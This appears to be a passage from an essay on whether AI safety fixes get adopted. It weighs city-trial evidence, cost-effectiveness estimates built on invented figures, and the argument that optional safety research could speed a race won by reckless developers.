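Adoption rises when a rule requires a fix, whatever held companies back before, so the rise doesn't show what the obstacle was. How far companies go beyond the rule is more informative. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text when EU law required it, but only for users in the EU, so it had obviously not just forgotten about watermarks. The emails about Heartbleed were enough to prompt extra repairs without a rule, so inattention explained at least part of that delay.

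City governments often left tested changes unused even though almost every obstacle to adoption was low. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that US city departments had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a small change to how the city communicated with people, such as a reworded letter. The departments had helped to run the trials and faced no rivals, but they adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

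The strength of the results made little difference to adoption. Departments adopted 30% of the changes that had a clear positive effect and 25% of those that had no effect or a harmful one. Whether the city already sent the letter or email mattered much more: departments adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages, but only 12% of the new messages. The researchers estimate that the adopted changes achieved a third of what the cities would have gained by adopting every effective one.

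In an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) checked whether the cost of printing and posting new messages explained the pattern. They looked at electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, and found the same pattern. They take this as support for organisational inertia, since a change to an existing letter goes out with the next mailing, while someone has to start a new one.

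That evidence counts against printing costs as an explanation, but less clearly against unlisted burdens in general. Staff still have to write a new email, get it approved and remember it the following year, all of which takes attention. The trials also didn't randomly assign cities to new or existing messages, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, a clear result in a city's own trial hardly raised adoption, so more evidence that an AI safeguard works may not raise adoption much either.

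### What is a narrow fix worth?

Suppose a particular kind of AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and a fix that costs $0.5 million to research would halve the risk wherever developers used it. If every developer adopted the fix, it would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, or 1 point per $1 million.

Now suppose that only developers responsible for 30% of the risk would consider the fix, that they adopt it with a probability of 0.4, and that persuading them costs another $2 million. The expected reduction is

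1% × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 percentage points.

The total cost is $2.5 million, so the work removes 0.024 points per $1 million. This is about 42 times less than with universal adoption, because incomplete adoption makes the benefit about eight times smaller and persuasion makes the total cost five times larger.

The fix may still be worth funding. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, reducing its probability by 0.06 percentage points is worth $60 million, or 24 times the money spent. The work would still be worthwhile if the true risk were a tenth of the estimate, but not if it were a hundredth. It is harder to tell whether the same money would do more elsewhere.

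One alternative is mainstream alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A hypothetical $10 million programme might have a 5% chance of finding a method that halves a 10% risk. If every developer adopted the method, the expected reduction would be 0.25 percentage points, or 0.025 per $1 million. That looks slightly better than the narrow fix, but the comparison is unfair because it assumes universal adoption of the new method.

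Developers can also refuse an alignment method, especially if it makes their models slower or weaker. They may prefer it to a narrow safeguard if it improves the product, as OpenAI's training of InstructGPT did. If developers responsible for 80% of the risk would consider the method and adopt it with a probability of 0.8, the programme removes 0.016 points per $1 million, less than the narrow fix. The table shows how easily this ranking changes.

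| Assumption changed | Narrow fix, points per $1 million | Alignment programme, points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Chance of adopting the fix is 20%, not 40% | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Persuasion costs $5 million, not $2 million | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| The fix addresses a 0.1% risk, not a 1% risk | 0.0024 | 0.016 |
| Alignment programme has a 10% chance of success, not 5% | 0.024 | 0.032 |
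| Alignment method is adopted no more widely than the fix | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| A law makes every developer use the fix | 0.2 | 0.016 |

These inputs are all invented, and real estimates of several of them could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the first row is a poor basis for choosing a career. The calculation is more useful for finding thresholds. With the other inputs unchanged, the narrow fix comes out ahead if its chance of adoption is above about 27%. A researcher can ask engineers at the relevant companies whether that is realistic, but nobody knows whether the chance of the disaster is 1% or 0.1%.

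An unused fix may also be adopted later. OpenAI had a working text watermark about three years before the EU's law gave it a reason to mark text. Suppose the research costs $0.5 million, nobody spends anything on persuasion, and there is a 20% chance that a law or an accident later makes every developer adopt the fix. If half of such fixes are out of date by then, the expected reduction is 0.05 points, or 0.1 per $1 million. That is about four times the figure for a fix that its inventors have to promote company by company.

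This is a reason to research fixes that will still work on later models, and to describe them in enough detail that a regulator could turn the description into a requirement. The calculation also makes the research look like better value than it is, because it leaves out the money somebody would have to spend campaigning for the law.

### Could optional safety research make things worse?

The calculation so far assumes that a fix does no harm where developers ignore it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, disputes this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Its argument has four premises:

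1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies, which follow stricter safety standards, develop more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers invent.

If all four hold, each new optional safeguard slows the cautious companies, and the reckless ones pull ahead and stay ahead. Safety research would then make it more likely that a reckless company builds the most powerful AI.

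The first premise is plausible because capable models attract investment and help with research. But a lead doesn't always grow. The post itself says that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, though it predicts that this will change.

The post calls the second premise perhaps its weakest, and the premise is especially weak for safeguards that cause little delay. A safeguard that slows work by 0.1% delays an 18-month project by about half a day, which is unlikely to decide a race. Forty safeguards that each slow work by 1% would delay it by nine months, which could decide one. The argument therefore applies better to a long list of demands than to a single fix that causes little delay.

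Few people would dispute the third premise as a comparison, but a cautious company can also cause a catastrophe. How much safer the research makes that company has to be weighed against any competitive position it loses.

Suppose a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to build the most powerful AI first. The risk of catastrophe is 4% if the cautious one is first and 10% if the reckless one is, so the overall risk is 7%. A new safeguard cuts the cautious company's risk to 3%. Adopting it raises the overall risk only if it also lowers that company's chance of finishing first from 50% to below about 43%. If the safeguard delays the company by half a day, it would hardly have that effect, but a nine-month delay might.

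Good evidence supports the fourth premise. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the cheap measures counted earlier from the AI Safety Index, and both are among the leading developers. These measures have evidently not ruined them, though a successful company can more easily afford safeguards.

Even when adoption is uneven, reckless companies may adopt some safeguards. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* concedes that safety research might spread a little everywhere, and could even leave the worst companies safer than a typical one would otherwise have been. A small spillover makes a large difference. If the reckless company in the example copies enough of the safeguard to cut its own risk from 10% to 9%, the research does net harm only if the cautious company's chance of finishing first falls below 33%.

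Gan's model also suggests that caution by one company helps a little. When one of the three companies slows to the pace they would all have agreed on, the other two cut the share of computing they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. But the companies in the model are equally dangerous at a given speed, so it doesn't cover the case where a reckless rival takes the lead.

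Safety research can also lose some of its value because people may use a technology less carefully once it becomes safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* warns that technical research alone may not be enough for this reason. The app, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, presents a scenario in which every company and government knows about a low-cost breakthrough. In Gan's model, AI would become safer, but by less than it should, because companies respond by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% with the faster racing. With larger improvements, racing cancels up to about a third of the gain.

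The closest thing to direct evidence on behaviour comes from a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback.

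The researchers planned to test whether a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, with nearly double the odds in the fullest versions of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, and those ahead fewer, although the evidence for this was weaker.

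If companies behave like the players in the game, a cautious company that falls behind may drop its safeguards, making uneven adoption more dangerous, but a reckless company with a comfortable lead might become more careful, making it less dangerous. We can't tell from the game which effect would be larger, because the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company also puts other people at risk.

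Supporters of the argument could try to help careful companies keep up, for example with cheaper computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their rivals. A government would also have to identify the careful developers, and every company would have a reason to look careful.

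Campaigns for regulation face much the same objection as optional research. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports an older version of it from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones. A law in one country could likewise slow developers there but not their foreign rivals. The uneven-adoption argument therefore supports rules that cover every serious competitor more strongly than it supports advocacy in general.

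### Who works on adoption?

A fix helps nobody until someone uses it, and few people seem to work on getting fixes adopted. Michael Dickens reviewed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities. The review's summary cites quick estimates that work on implementation gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that three times as many people research AI governance as campaign for it.

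He uses "implementation" mainly to mean talking to policymakers and drafting laws. He thinks researchers already have some idea of how to regulate AI, but very few people turn those ideas into legal clauses. Research also takes years to produce agreement, and he fears that powerful AI will arrive first.

These figures are rough. Dickens spent three months on the review, has no background in policy and says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research and advocacy. The estimate also seems to leave out the engineers AI companies pay to add safeguards to their products. Anthropic put many people on that work for its classifiers, so it is not always neglected.

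Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies invest too little in preparing a joint response to AI failures because each investor bears the cost while the whole industry benefits. Work on adoption has the same problem, which plausibly explains the shortage. A researcher who spends a year helping five companies install somebody else's safeguard benefits the public but may have nothing to publish.

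Neglect alone doesn't prove that the next $1 million should go to adoption. In the narrow-fix example, suppose there were only a 5% chance that developers would adopt the fix if nobody promoted it. The $0.5 million of research would then remove 0.0075 points by itself, or 0.015 per $1 million. To match that rate, the $2 million of persuasion would have to raise the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points, to 25%.

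That target is demanding compared with the apparent gains from the Michigan campaign, the Heartbleed emails and the federal patching deadlines, which ranged from about five to 15 points. But an email costs far less than $2 million, and a dozen AI developers are easier to approach individually than thousands of households.

Dickens interprets the evidence as showing that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he has no direct evidence for this. Some people he respects believe that advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why. Persuading a company's engineers is also a different task from protesting, so studies of protests provide little evidence about it.

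Some of the missing work lies outside the AI companies. *The Factory Gate Fallacy* argues that every organisation that adopts AI needs named people responsible for its safety and security. Its author has a background in cybersecurity and acknowledges that this shapes the argument. The case is strongest for organisations that run their own copies of open-weight models, as a hospital might, because they have to install any fix themselves.

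Researchers can also do part of this work while still designing a fix. DellaVigna and colleagues recommend considering the barriers to adoption from the start of a trial, because the cities rarely adopted anything that needed a new routine. A researcher with a new test for deception could write it to fit into the test suite that a company already runs before each launch, and ask the engineers who maintain the suite what format they need.
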